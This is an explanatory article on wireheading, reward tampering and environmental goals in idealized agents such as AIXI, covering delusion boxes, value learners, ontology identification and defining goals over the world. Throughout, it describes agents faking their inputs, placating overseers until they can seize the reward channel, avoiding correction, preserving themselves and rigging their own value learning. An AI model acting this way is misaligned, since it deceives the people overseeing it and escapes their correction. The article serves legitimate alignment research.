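# Specifying goals about the external world rather than an agent's percepts or reward

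## Why an agent that maximizes reward would take control of its inputs

Designers usually give an artificial agent its goal by scoring something the agent receives, such as a number an overseer enters, a points total or a camera reading. But they care about the state of the world which that input is meant to represent. An agent that is very good at raising its score may find it easier to tamper with the input than to change the world. Between 2011 and 2015, a few AI safety theorists analyzed this problem for idealized agents and proposed defining goals over the external world instead of the agent's inputs.

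*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes an agent that receives a video stream as input and gets reward only when smiling human faces appear in the picture. The designers presumably want happy people, but the agent can get its reward by putting a photograph full of smiling faces in front of the camera and making sure the photograph stays there.

At each step, such an agent takes an action and then receives a *percept*, which is all the input it gets from its environment at that step. Here the percept consists of a video frame (the observation) and a *reward*, a number that designers build or train the agent to maximize. The *interaction history* is the full sequence of actions and percepts so far. An *environmental goal*, such as people being happy, concerns the outside world, regardless of what the agent's sensors detect. The photograph produces the same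 percepts as happy people would, without making anyone happier.

This is usually called *wireheading*, which means getting high reward by controlling the reward or sensory channel instead of doing the intended task. *Reward tampering* is a closely related term for any improper influence by an agent on the process that computes its reward, whether on the reward function or on the information fed into it. *Reward hacking* is broader, because it also includes exploiting a badly written task without touching the reward process. For example, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a robot that earns reward for moving forward without hitting anything and soon learns to turn in circles. The robot's sensors and reward counter work correctly, and a better-written reward would fix the fault. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025)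 makes the same distinction and adds that wireheading needs a different kind of remedy, an architecture in which the agent cannot come to control its reward signal.

### An ideal reward maximizer

The argument concerns agents that are extremely good at maximizing reward, and the theory has a standard specimen. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is an idealized agent that weighs all computable environments by simplicity and maximizes expected reward. No computer could run it exactly. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice of action at step k in one line:

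$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \,[r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a computer program that might describe the environment. U is a universal computer that runs q on the agent's actions and outputs percepts, each made of an observation o and a reward r. The last sum runs over all programs whose output matches a given sequence of percepts and weights each by 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. The square bracket adds up the rewards from the present step k to the final step m of the agent's life. The alternating sums and maxima describe how AIXI plans. It works back from the last step to the present one, averaging over the percepts that might arrive and choosing the best action in reply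 to each. AIXI learns by eliminating programs that fail to reproduce the history as it grows.

Shane Legg and Hutter made a measure of intelligence from the same ingredients in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They had surveyed some 70 informal definitions, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), and settled on an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In Soares's notation, the Legg-Hutter score of an agent A is

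$$LH(A) := \sum_{M \in T_r} 2^{-\langle M \rangle} \cdot R_M(A)$$

Here M is an environment, again a computer program, and ⟨M⟩ is the number of bits needed to specify it. R_M(A) is the total reward that A collects in M. The set T_r contains the environments in which that total stays between 0 and 1 for every agent, which keeps the sum finite. AIXI sets the upper limit of this score, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses AIXI as that limit.

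The informal definition refers to goals, but the formula replaces them with rewards. Neither formula has a term for the state of the environment. A program affects AIXI's choices only through the percepts it outputs, so AIXI values a world full of happy people and a world with a photograph of happy people in front of the camera equally if both produce the same rewards.

AIXI is also unusual in that it stands outside its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons without thinking of themselves as inside the game. This separation protects the agent's program from interference but not its reward, because the camera, the cable and the person with the reward button are all part of the environment, where the agent's actions can affect them.

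### MIRI's argument

*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), a research agenda that MIRI later reissued as *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, notes that agents with a high Legg-Hutter score are extremely effective at getting rewarding observations. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that such agents are likely to find clever ways to seize their observation channel, rather than work out which feature of the world the reward was meant to track and then improve that feature.

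Soares argues in his report that an agent that maximizes reward pursues the designers' actual goal only where achieving it is the way to get the reward with the fewest resources. Better sensors make deception take more resources, but the agent then has an incentive to build a Potemkin village, a sham just good enough to trigger the reward. Designers would have to guarantee that no such sham takes fewer resources than achieving the goal, which is hard because they would have to think of every sham first. Soares illustrates this with an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported in 2002. They used a genetic search process, which evolves designs by variation and selection, to look for a circuit that oscillates. The process instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio that amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers.

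Soares expects that having people watch the agent and penalize any move toward the reward channel would work only for a while. A capable learner will conclude from the penalties that humans control the channel. The plan that earns the most reward is then to placate the programmers, avoid whatever they punish, and look for a way to take the channel from them permanently. The overseers would see the agent's behavior improve throughout. Soares and Fallenstein make the same point in the agenda, and both texts cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) for it.

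This argument is informal and concerns a limiting case. For AIXI, the conclusion follows almost from the definition, provided that some sequence of actions would secure the channel and AIXI has learned this. For an agent with a high but imperfect score, the conclusion is only probable, so Soares writes "very likely". The score is an average over a vast range of environments, so an agent could score well and still miss the opportunity in ours. Experiments are needed to determine whether the agents people actually train behave this way.

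Soares concludes that if an agent can get a high score by capturing a camera, the score does not measure how well the agent would fulfill a given set of goals, and no patch within a framework of sensory rewards will make it do so. A proper measure has to evaluate what happened in the environment. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) expresses this contrast mathematically using *utility functions*, which assign a number to each possible outcome. The agent's utility function takes interaction histories as its inputs, while the designers' utility function takes sequences of world states. A sequence with happy people in it and a sequence with only a photograph of them can produce the same history, so the agent's function must give both the same utility, even if the designers' function does not.

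In the 2014 agenda, this leads into another problem, ontology identification, which is how to find the parts of a world-model (the agent's internal representation of its environment) that correspond to the things a goal is about. MIRI's next agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), covers this under its own heading, "generalizable environmental goals". There, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues observe that tricking your sensors into perceiving a sandwich does not put a sandwich in the room. They also suggest that the whole problem of reward hacking, by which they mean an AI system seizing the mechanism that dispenses its reward, stems from a failure to specify suitable environmental goals.

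### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau had already given the problem a more exact form in 2011. They split the environment in two. An inner environment produces an observation, and on its way to the agent the observation passes through a *delusion box*, their model of any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs before it receives them. If the inner environment produces oᵉ, the agent receives

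$$o = d(o^e)$$

At the start, d is the identity function, which changes nothing. But each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary act in the inner environment and a program for the box, so the agent chooses d at every step. The inner environment receives only the act. The agent does not know in advance that its actions divide in this way, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to give the box's existence as high a probability as the argument needs.

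They then put four agents in front of the box. All four plan the way AIXI does, but they differ in their utility functions and in how they weigh the future.

| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its latest percept, from 0 to 1 | Sets the reward to 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a fixed goal, once | Produces the shortest string of observations that meets the goal |
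| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of its next observation | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out candidate environments | Does not use it consistently |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, the one that learns from reward, a short calculation shows when it will turn to the box. Let P(DB) be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and r̄ the reward it expects without using the box. Suppose it programs the box to output a reward of 1. If the box exists it gets 1, and if not it gets at worst 0, so this course is worth at least P(DB). Suppose instead that it leaves the box alone. If the box exists it gets r̄, and if not it gets at best 1, so this course is worth at most

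$$P(DB)\cdot\bar r + (1 - P(DB))\cdot 1 \;=\; 1 - P(DB)\,(1-\bar r)$$

Using the box is certain to be better once P(DB) exceeds that quantity. Collecting the terms in P(DB) gives P(DB) · (2 − r̄) > 1, or

$$P(DB) > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that expects a reward of only r̄ = 0.2 from honest work will use the box by the time it is about 56% sure that the box exists. The threshold is about 67% at r̄ = 0.5 and about 91% at r̄ = 0.9. These thresholds are upper bounds, because the derivation assumes the worst about a failed attempt and the best about honest work in a world with no box. If honest work yielded r̄ whether or not the box existed, the threshold would fall to r̄ itself, or 20% in the first case. Higher rewards for honest work therefore delay the switch, but they prevent it only if the agent already expects the maximum reward.

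The goal-seeking agent is a more instructive case because it has no reward signal. Its utility function specifies a goal, and it gets utility once, when it reaches that goal, with the value halving for every step of delay. Suppose honest work takes ten steps, and the shortest string of observations that would satisfy the goal is three steps long. By Ring and Orseau's argument, the agent will use the box as soon as it gives the box a probability above 2 to the power 3 − 10, or 1 in 128. Removing the reward channel therefore doesn't prevent self-delusion, because the agent's goal is a function of its observations alone and the box can produce any observations. If the faked string saved no time, the bound would give the agent no reason to use the box, which is another form of Soares's point about effort.

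The prediction-seeking agent uses the box because the inner environment is complicated and will keep surprising it, while it can easily predict a sequence it wrote itself. Once it assigns a probability above one half to the box's existence, it programs the box to replace its observations of the world with a predictable stream.

The same stream is worthless to the knowledge-seeking agent. Its utility rises as its history eliminates candidate environments, and observations it has written itself can at most confirm that it lives in some environment with a delusion box. To tell those environments apart, it needs real observations from the inner one. Its utility function is computed from the history, like those of the other three agents, but fabricated inputs don't raise its utility because they carry no information. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best suited to serve as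 a general artificial intelligence. However, its goal is knowledge, so designers can't give it a different goal, such as making a sandwich or curing a disease.

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" rather than theorems and support them with "arguments", though they give proofs where they can. The statement about the knowledge-seeker covers only an ideal version that already knows its true environment, but they expect the learning version to behave similarly. In their setup, using the box also takes no effort, while real deception usually does. Taylor and colleagues note that an agent with a sandwich to deliver has no clear reason to build a virtual reality, since delivering the sandwich is probably easier. They think an agent is more likely to choose the box when its task is very difficult.

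### What the agent does next

Hutter considered whether AIXI in a robot body would hack its reward system and guessed "likely no", because a robot that did so would die and lose its long-term reward. He cited Ring and Orseau for the opposing view. His guess depends on the tampering being fatal, and an agent that plans far ahead would look for a way to tamper and stay alive.

In Ring and Orseau's second model, the environment can read and overwrite the agent's code, so the agent can die, in the sense that another program replaces it. They analyze a special case with only two possible programs, the original reward learner and a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets the box to output zero. The reward learner still sees the world, since it needs to falsify only the reward and can let the rest of each observation through.

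The optimal reward learner keeps its reward at 1 while its original code is running, and the reward drops to 0 if the simpleton replaces it. This matches the utility function of an agent whose only purpose is to survive, which is 1 when the code is intact and 0 otherwise. Both agents look equally far ahead, so the optimal reward learner behaves identically to the optimal survival agent, whatever task its designers intended. This result covers only a narrow setup with two programs and an agent that already knows its environment, though Ring and Orseau consider it reasonable to assume that the result extends to learning agents in the real world. The goal-seeker is a less settled case, because it has to blind itself to use the box. Ring and Orseau suggest it might first find a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then delude itself there.

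Daniel Dewey, who proposed an alternative to reward maximizers, pointed out that an agent in control of its own reward would keep acquiring resources to protect that reward from interruption. People could interrupt it by switching the agent off or restoring the original reward channel. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that even before a reward maximizer tampers with its reward, the prospect of doing so gives it a reason to preserve itself and deceive its overseers. The reward after a takeover could be so much larger that, until then, the agent might do its assigned work only to avoid suspicion.

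## Judging plans by a utility function over the world

Most of the proposed remedies have the agent predict what will happen in the world and score that future with its current utility function. A reward maximizer, by contrast, predicts what its reward channel will report and chooses the plan with the highest total. Under the proposed approach, the agent would gain nothing by putting a photograph in front of the camera, because its current function gives little utility to a future with a photograph and no happy people. It would also gain nothing by replacing its utility function with one that is always satisfied. The new function would score every future highly, but the agent would use its current function to decide whether to make the change, and the change does not serve that function.

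*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) compares this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives people the most pleasant delusions but makes them useless to the real world. A reward maximizer would enter the machine, but an agent with a utility function over states of the environment would not.

### Dewey's three decision rules

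Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, worked this out in AIXI's setting by comparing three agents. At step k, each of them chooses its action by the same formula:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{h} P(h \mid h_{<k}\,a_k)\; V(h)$$

Here h<sub>&lt;k</sub> is the interaction history so far, and h is a complete history that continues it to the final step m. P is the probability the agent assigns to h if the agent now takes action a_k. The agents differ only in V(h), the value they assign to a complete history.

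| Agent | V(h) | Where the goal comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximizer | $r_k + \cdots + r_m$ | The rewards that arrive |
| Observation-utility maximizer | $U(h)$ | A utility function that the designers write |
| Value learner | $\sum_U P(U \mid h)\,U(h)$ | Several candidate utility functions, weighted by how probable the history makes each one |

The observation-utility maximizer needs no reward channel, but its designers must specify all of U in advance. The value learner lets them leave the goal partly open. It weights the candidate utility functions by the evidence it would have at the end of each possible future, rather than by the evidence it has now. In the forum post *Value learners & wireheading*, a drone has to bring you a sandwich and can fly either to your home or to your workplace. Suppose it considers you equally likely to be at either place, a correct delivery is worth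 1, and finding out where you are subtracts 0.1. If the drone judged its plans by its present weights, flying to either place would be worth 0.5, and finding out first would only lower that to 0.4. Under Dewey's rule, finding out and then delivering correctly is worth 0.9.

### Tampering with the sensors

An observation-utility maximizer also has a camera, and its utility function takes histories rather than world states as input. Dewey replies that a properly designed function accounts for how reliable the sensors are. If the agent tampers with them, its history will contain evidence of the tampering, and later observations will no longer count as evidence about the world.

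The goal of Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent depends on its observations but not its actions. Dewey's utility function depends on both, so it can give different utilities to real and faked observations that look the same, because only the history with the faked ones includes the action that programmed the delusion box.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if some fixed policy reliably does the task, designers can in principle write a function of the history that gives reward only while the agent follows that policy, so the agent gains nothing by tampering. But anyone who could write this function could program the policy directly, without needing a utility function.

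A useful function has to recognize both success and tampering, even when they come about in ways its designers never thought of. The designers would need to know what each sequence of actions does to the sensors, so they would have to build a good model of the environment into U before the agent had learned anything. Soares's objection to sensory rewards, that someone must foresee every sham, also applies here. Nor can the function detect tampering that leaves no trace in the history, as might happen if a passer-by put up the photograph unnoticed.

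### AIXI with any utility function

Dewey's formula covers a life of m steps. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extended AIXI to utility functions over histories that may go on forever. They were motivated partly by AI alignment. A reward maximizer would arguably seek power whatever rewards its creators gave it, so Wyeth and Hutter want a version of AIXI whose goal people can specify.

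An optimal policy provably exists if the utility function is *continuous*, which means that a long enough initial stretch of a history determines its utility to any desired precision. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t earns 1 − 1/t. The agent should press at some point, but waiting one more step is always better.

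A second difficulty is that AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. This happens because some of the programs it considers predict a few percepts and then output nothing more, and no algorithm can filter them all out. If the missing probability is interpreted as the chance that the agent dies, the utility function must also score histories that stop. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating it as ignorance about what comes next. The agent then considers every way of assigning the missing probability to continuing histories and plans for the worst case.

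The choice can reverse a decision. In one of their examples, action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each use carries a one-half chance that the interaction ends before the payment arrives. Rewards at step t count for 2^(−t). Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always taking action 2 is worth

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2 = \frac{2}{3}$$

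and the agent plays safe. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation still pays 1 at every step, because 1 is the smallest reward available. The risky policy is then worth 4/3, and the agent takes the risk. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death, though they add that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. They call the analysis exploratory. Their utility functions also take histories as inputs, so designers would face the same task as with Dewey's.

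### Steering a value learner

Dewey claims that a value learner cannot purposely shift the probability of any of its utility functions. For an agent that learns its goal as it would learn any other fact, this follows from probability theory. Averaged over the observations o that might follow an action a, the agent's later belief in U equals its present belief:

$$\sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,P(U \mid a, o) \;=\; P(U \mid a) \;=\; P(U)$$

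The first equality always holds for a single consistent set of probabilities. The second assumes that the action has no bearing on which utility function is correct. But in Dewey's rule, the designers supply P(U | h) separately from the agent's predictions about the world, so the two may be inconsistent.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) gives an example of an agent whose beliefs about what is good don't match the answer it expects from its programmers. The agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it gives equal probability to "cake is good" and "death is good". It can ask its programmers which is true, and their answer will settle the matter. Suppose it already knows they will answer "cake". If it asks, it will value only cake and bake one, for a utility of 1. If it doesn't ask, its weights stay at 50–50 and it causes three deaths, for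 a utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. So it avoids asking. A consistent agent that could predict the answer would already believe that cake is good.

The missing requirement, which Armstrong calls *conservation of expected ethics*, is that no action may change the expected probability that a given utility function is correct. This requirement is too weak. Suppose the agent can make three of either cake or death but only one of the other, and will learn which is easier before it acts. Its expected utility is 1.5, since it will make three of whichever is easier. If it expects to hear that the moral option is the harder one, its expected utility falls to 1, so it has a reason not to listen. Not listening still meets the requirement, because the statement treats cake and death alike and the expected probability that each is moral stays at one half. Armstrong's full condition therefore requires the expected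 probability to stay the same given any fact. He does not know how to build an agent that meets this condition, and suspects it may be too strong to be useful.

Everitt and Hutter's 2016 design treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. They prove that a learner which assumes every observed reward is accurate behaves exactly like a reward maximizer, because it can tamper with the evidence until an easily satisfied function looks correct. They therefore allow an action only if the rewards the agent predicts from it match the rewards implied by its beliefs about utility. They prove that this removes the incentive to tamper when the agent acts only once.

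Keeping the probabilities steady does not prevent all steering. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss will decide whether it plays white or black, and it will earn reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the reward functions assigned to the two results, so that it earns reward if its opponent wins. Each function has a probability of one half either way, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

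Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *unriggable* if the agent's policy cannot change the expected reward function, as in the chess case. They call it *uninfluenceable* if the history serves only as evidence about which environment μ the agent is in, and the environment determines how probable each reward function R is:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

Their main example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Banking would give the child a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the parents are sure to agree, asking either one only reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses the goal by choosing whom to ask. The child would ask the mother even if doing so reduced the reward by 1 under both reward functions, since 10 − 1 is still more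 than 1. In a grid version where both parents would say "doctor", a simple learning program avoided them and went straight to the money. Its own estimate of its reward was 4.9, but its reward under the correct function was −0.1.

The 2020 paper's remedy is to define the goal by something the agent cannot influence. An agent told to maximize "the reward that will be in this envelope in an hour" can write the note in the envelope itself. If the instruction refers instead to the reward that people would have written had they never switched the agent on, a forged note is no evidence of what that reward is. This method works for any learning process. However, Armstrong and colleagues expect that any process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers have to settle a great deal beforehand.

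### Hibbard's two steps

Dewey's U(h) has to work out what the world is like and also decide how good it is. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, separates the two jobs. The agent first looks for the model that best explains its history, favoring short models:

$$q_0 = \arg\max_q P(h \mid q)\,2^{-|q|}$$

It then computes utility from the internal states z of that model, weighted by their probability given the history:

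$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q_0)\;u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

The result is still a function of the history, but observations now count only as evidence about z.

Hibbard tests this in two tiny environments where the agent can overwrite its own observations. In one, three true-or-false variables follow a fixed pattern, except that at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them takes the wrong value. The agent observes two of them and gets utility 1 whenever its action matches the third, which it has to infer. The longer it watches fabricated values, the more likely it is to miss a departure from the pattern, so it doesn't overwrite its observations.

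In the other environment, the agent has to predict a variable that it does observe. The variable holds its value for four steps and then takes a random one. The agent can be certain on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, so its average utility is 0.875. If it kept overwriting its observations, it could only guess, and its average would be 0.5. The example depends on the agent learning in training that the variable is separate from its observation of it. It can learn this because the old value comes back when it overwrites the observation for a step or two and then stops. A utility function tied to the observation itself would have made overwriting worthwhile.

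Hibbard's general explanation is that the agent must keep observing the world because it needs accurate estimates of it to earn utility. He notes an exception for deterministic environments, where an agent with an accurate model can predict everything and would lose no utility if it stopped observing. Fabricated observations would still bring it no utility.

Everitt and Hutter divide the state of the environment into the state of the agent's sensors and everything else. They prove that an agent whose utility depends only on everything else has no direct incentive to delude itself. The restriction is needed because sensors are part of the world too. A utility function over world states could give its highest value to the state in which the reward sensor reads 1, and an agent with that function would tamper with the sensor.

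The proposal also depends on the agent learning an accurate model. Hibbard argues that the agent in his first example is very likely to find the right model, though coincidences in its data could suggest others. No known algorithm finds the best model in general. The designers must describe what they care about before the model exists, and the utility function fails if the description matches nothing in the model or more than one thing. Hibbard assumes that some algorithm can do the matching, and thinks people know enough about the physical world to write workable descriptions.

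### Tracing incentives through a diagram

To get results that apply beyond particular examples, Everitt and colleagues use *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows connect an agent's decisions, the events those decisions can affect, and the rewards the agent is maximizing. Influencing an event can help the agent get reward only if the event lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to a reward. If there is no such path, the diagram proves that the agent has no incentive to influence the event, however capable it is. Finding a path does not prove that the agent has an incentive, because an arrow shows only that one thing could affect another.

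They apply the method to both kinds of reward tampering, starting with changes to the reward function itself and then turning to false inputs.

Their standard example is a grid where an agent pushes objects into a goal area, earning 1 for each diamond there and losing 1 for each rock. A simplified version has one diamond, three rocks, and a tile the agent can step on to make each rock count as +1.

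| Plan | Reward the agent would observe | Score by the original function |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the diamond only | 1 | 1 |
| Step on the tile, then deliver everything | 4 | −2 |

A reward maximizer steps on the tile because doing so yields a reward of 4, while delivering the diamond yields 1. An agent that scores both futures with its current reward function delivers the diamond, because stepping on the tile then scores −2 and delivering the diamond still scores 1. Everitt and colleagues credit this solution to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

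Judging plans by the current utility function protects a mistaken function from change as firmly as a good one. In the full version of the example, the agent starts with a function that rewards rocks, and a user standing in the grid will correct the function if the agent passes by. An agent that foresees how the correction would change its later behavior avoids the user and gathers rocks.

The agent can avoid this by planning as if its current function would govern all its future actions, even though it won't. It then has no reason to seek or avoid a correction, so it passes the user and ends up gathering diamonds. The proof assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that the rewards it assigns depend only on the state of the world, not on what the reward function later becomes. The first assumption can fail in practice. If others can read the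 agent's reward function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

The agent could also treat the designers' intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it. Under similar assumptions, its only incentive to influence the corrections is to make them more informative. This usually helps, but it could lead the agent to interrogate the user by force. The agent also needs a model of how the user's behavior reflects the intended function. The designers have to specify this model correctly, because the agent never observes the intended rewards and so can't learn it from data.

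To deal with false inputs to the reward function, Everitt and colleagues develop Hibbard's idea by giving the function the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. The agent might then alter the model that produces those beliefs. Retraining the model could also change how it represents them. If the old model represents "90% sure of state 1" as (0.9, 0.1) and the new one represents it as (0.1, 0.9), an unchanged reward function would start to reward the opposite behavior. An agent that plans as if its current model will stay in use has no incentive to change it, provided that the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

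Even then, the remedy works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent can earn reward by getting into a belief state that the function incorrectly scores as success.

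## Connecting the goal to the right things in the agent's world-model

A utility function over a world-model works only if its terms refer to the right parts of that model. In the grid examples, the designers already knew which variable stood for a diamond. But *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that an agent learns its world-model in training. A trained network may hold an accurate model of a room without any list of which of its numbers represent the table.

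Taylor and colleagues say designers would have to supply three things for agents like Dewey's and Hibbard's: the form of world states, prior probabilities for the candidate utility functions, and a rule that relates utility functions to what the agent observes. Everitt and Hutter treat reward as evidence, which helps with the rule but does not settle the other two.

### Counting diamonds

Soares uses a deliberately simple goal, in which the agent's score is the amount of diamond in the world. He defines this as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. AIXI's models of the world are programs, and only their outputs have a known meaning, so computing the score requires finding where a program represents those atoms. This is a case of ontology identification, where an *ontology* is the set of things that a model or a goal treats as existing.

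He expects any detailed model of our world to contain something that roughly corresponds to atoms. But in a model based on quantum mechanics, atoms are a pattern with many edge cases rather than a basic part, just as water is in a model made of atoms.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes what could happen if designers fixed an agent's ontology in advance. In the example, they build a version of AIXI that considers only universes made of classical atoms, so that counting diamonds is easy. In our universe, its experiments would reveal quantum effects. The simplest explanation it could consider would be that a giant computer, made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside that imaginary computer, and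 it is hard to say what it would do in ours.

The link between an agent's goal and its world-model could break long before the agent discovers new physics. A practical agent would represent an airplane by its wings for some purposes and by its atoms for others, and the link might break just because the agent finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds. Restoring the link can also require a value judgment. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and the original goal doesn't specify whether a diamond made of it counts.

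A commenter on the Arbital article objects that the problem is an artifact of the diamond example, which encourages designers to write down a model of the world and define diamond inside it. The commenter argues that an agent that had learned from its percepts what a programmer is could use the same learning process to find programmers in a new physical theory. The commenter agrees that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a problem, but considers this a strange way to approach it. If the objection is right, the difficulty lies in how an agent learns what a goal refers to.

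Experimenters can learn something about an agent's world-model by watching what it does. *Math for AI safety* presents a theorem for cases where they know the agent's utility function and can change variables in its environment. If the agent always acts optimally, they can work out from its choices exactly how all the variables that influence its utility depend on each other. But the experimenters must choose the variables, so they learn only how the agent relates things that people can already name.

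### Carrying a goal over to a new model

Designers might instead start the agent with a simple model they understand, define the goal in that model, and translate it whenever the agent adopts a better one. Peter de Blanc proposed a method for this translation in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems* (2011). An *ontological crisis* occurs when an agent's goal is no longer well defined in its new model. Defining the goal by percepts would avoid the crisis, since percepts stay the same when the model changes, but de Blanc rejects this because the agent might then manipulate its reward signal.

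His method uses a translation τ that gives, for each state s₁ of the new model, a probability for each state s₀ of the old one. The new utility function is the average of the old one under those probabilities:

$$U_1(s_1) = \sum_{s_0} \tau(s_0 \mid s_1)\,U_0(s_0)$$

A program searches for τ together with a second translation, from the old model to the new one, and chooses the pair that lets each model simulate the other as closely as possible. For example, it translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the result of an action there, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's prediction. It does the same for the agent's sensor readings.

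De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the new middle position almost evenly between the two old middle positions. The translated goal was still to stand at the right end.

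This is an easy case, because the agent can see when it has reached the goal. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states, assumes the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and takes too much computation for large models. It also requires a first model that people understand, which an agent that learns from scratch may never have.

### Learning the goal from examples

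Another option is to teach the goal by example. Taylor and colleagues imagine training a system to put food in a room. People place objects on a scale in front of a camera and label the readings, or someone in the room presses a button whenever there is food. These examples fit the intended goal, but they equally fit the goal of fooling the camera, the scale and the person.

Their proposal begins with a state G in which there is certainly a sandwich in the room, perhaps because the system watched a person put it there. A *feature map* φ then reduces each state S of the learned model to a short list of numbers, and utility depends on how close those numbers are to the ones for G:

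$$U(S) = -\lVert \varphi(S) - \varphi(G) \rVert$$

Everything depends on which differences between states φ preserves. Taylor and colleagues compare three states:

- In state A, the system has put a real sandwich in the room.
- In state B, it has put a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, and has tricked the person into pressing the button.
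- In state C, it has unplugged its sensors and connected itself to a virtual world, which works like Ring and Orseau's delusion box.

A and B produce the same observations now, but moving the camera would reveal the printed paper in B. If designers choose φ to help predict the observations that would follow any future actions, φ will probably give A and B different values. But φ(C) may equal φ(A), because a good enough virtual world responds to every action just as the real room would.

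To exclude C, Taylor and colleagues suggest looking at how the system got there. Just before it entered the virtual world, it could still have backed out and seen that there was no sandwich. That earlier state, C′, therefore predicts different observations from A, and φ should place it far from A. If φ can change only slowly, C has to be close to C′ and so must also be far from A. Suppose C′ is 5 units from A and φ can move at most 1 unit per step. Then

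$$\lVert \varphi(C)-\varphi(A)\rVert \;\ge\; \lVert \varphi(C')-\varphi(A)\rVert - \lVert \varphi(C)-\varphi(C')\rVert \;\ge\; 5-1 \;=\; 4$$

But this limits only what can happen in one step. If the system enters the virtual world over five steps, perhaps by switching one sensor at a time, the guaranteed distance falls by 1 at each step, from 5 to 0. The slowness limit then no longer rules out φ(C) = φ(A). With a limit of 0.1 units per step, the same route would take fifty steps. The designers can't reduce the limit to zero, because φ also has to change when the system delivers a real sandwich. Taylor and colleagues present the idea as a research direction and say it still needs to be formalized and studied.

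### What the labeled examples have in common

Abram Demski, in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), compares three ways of using examples to teach an agent to build bridges. The first is to train a classifier on the agent's observations. The agent can satisfy the classifier by playing a video of a bridge in front of its own camera. Designers can add such tricks to the training data as negative examples, but they would again have to foresee every trick, which is even harder if the agent keeps learning while the classifier stays the same.

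The second approach trains the classifier on states of the agent's world-model, which the agent learns separately by predicting its observations. The agent might reject even a trick that no example covered, because the trick doesn't involve physically building a bridge. If the world-model changes, designers can retrain the classifier on the original examples, which is also a possible way to resolve de Blanc's crisis.

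However, people labeled those examples, and their labeling is also an event in the world that the model can represent. The classifier could therefore learn "a situation that people labeled as a bridge for this training set" instead of "a bridge". If people mislabeled three of 1,000 examples, "a bridge" matches 997 labels, while "whatever people labeled as a bridge" matches all 1,000. If people made no mistakes, both match every label.

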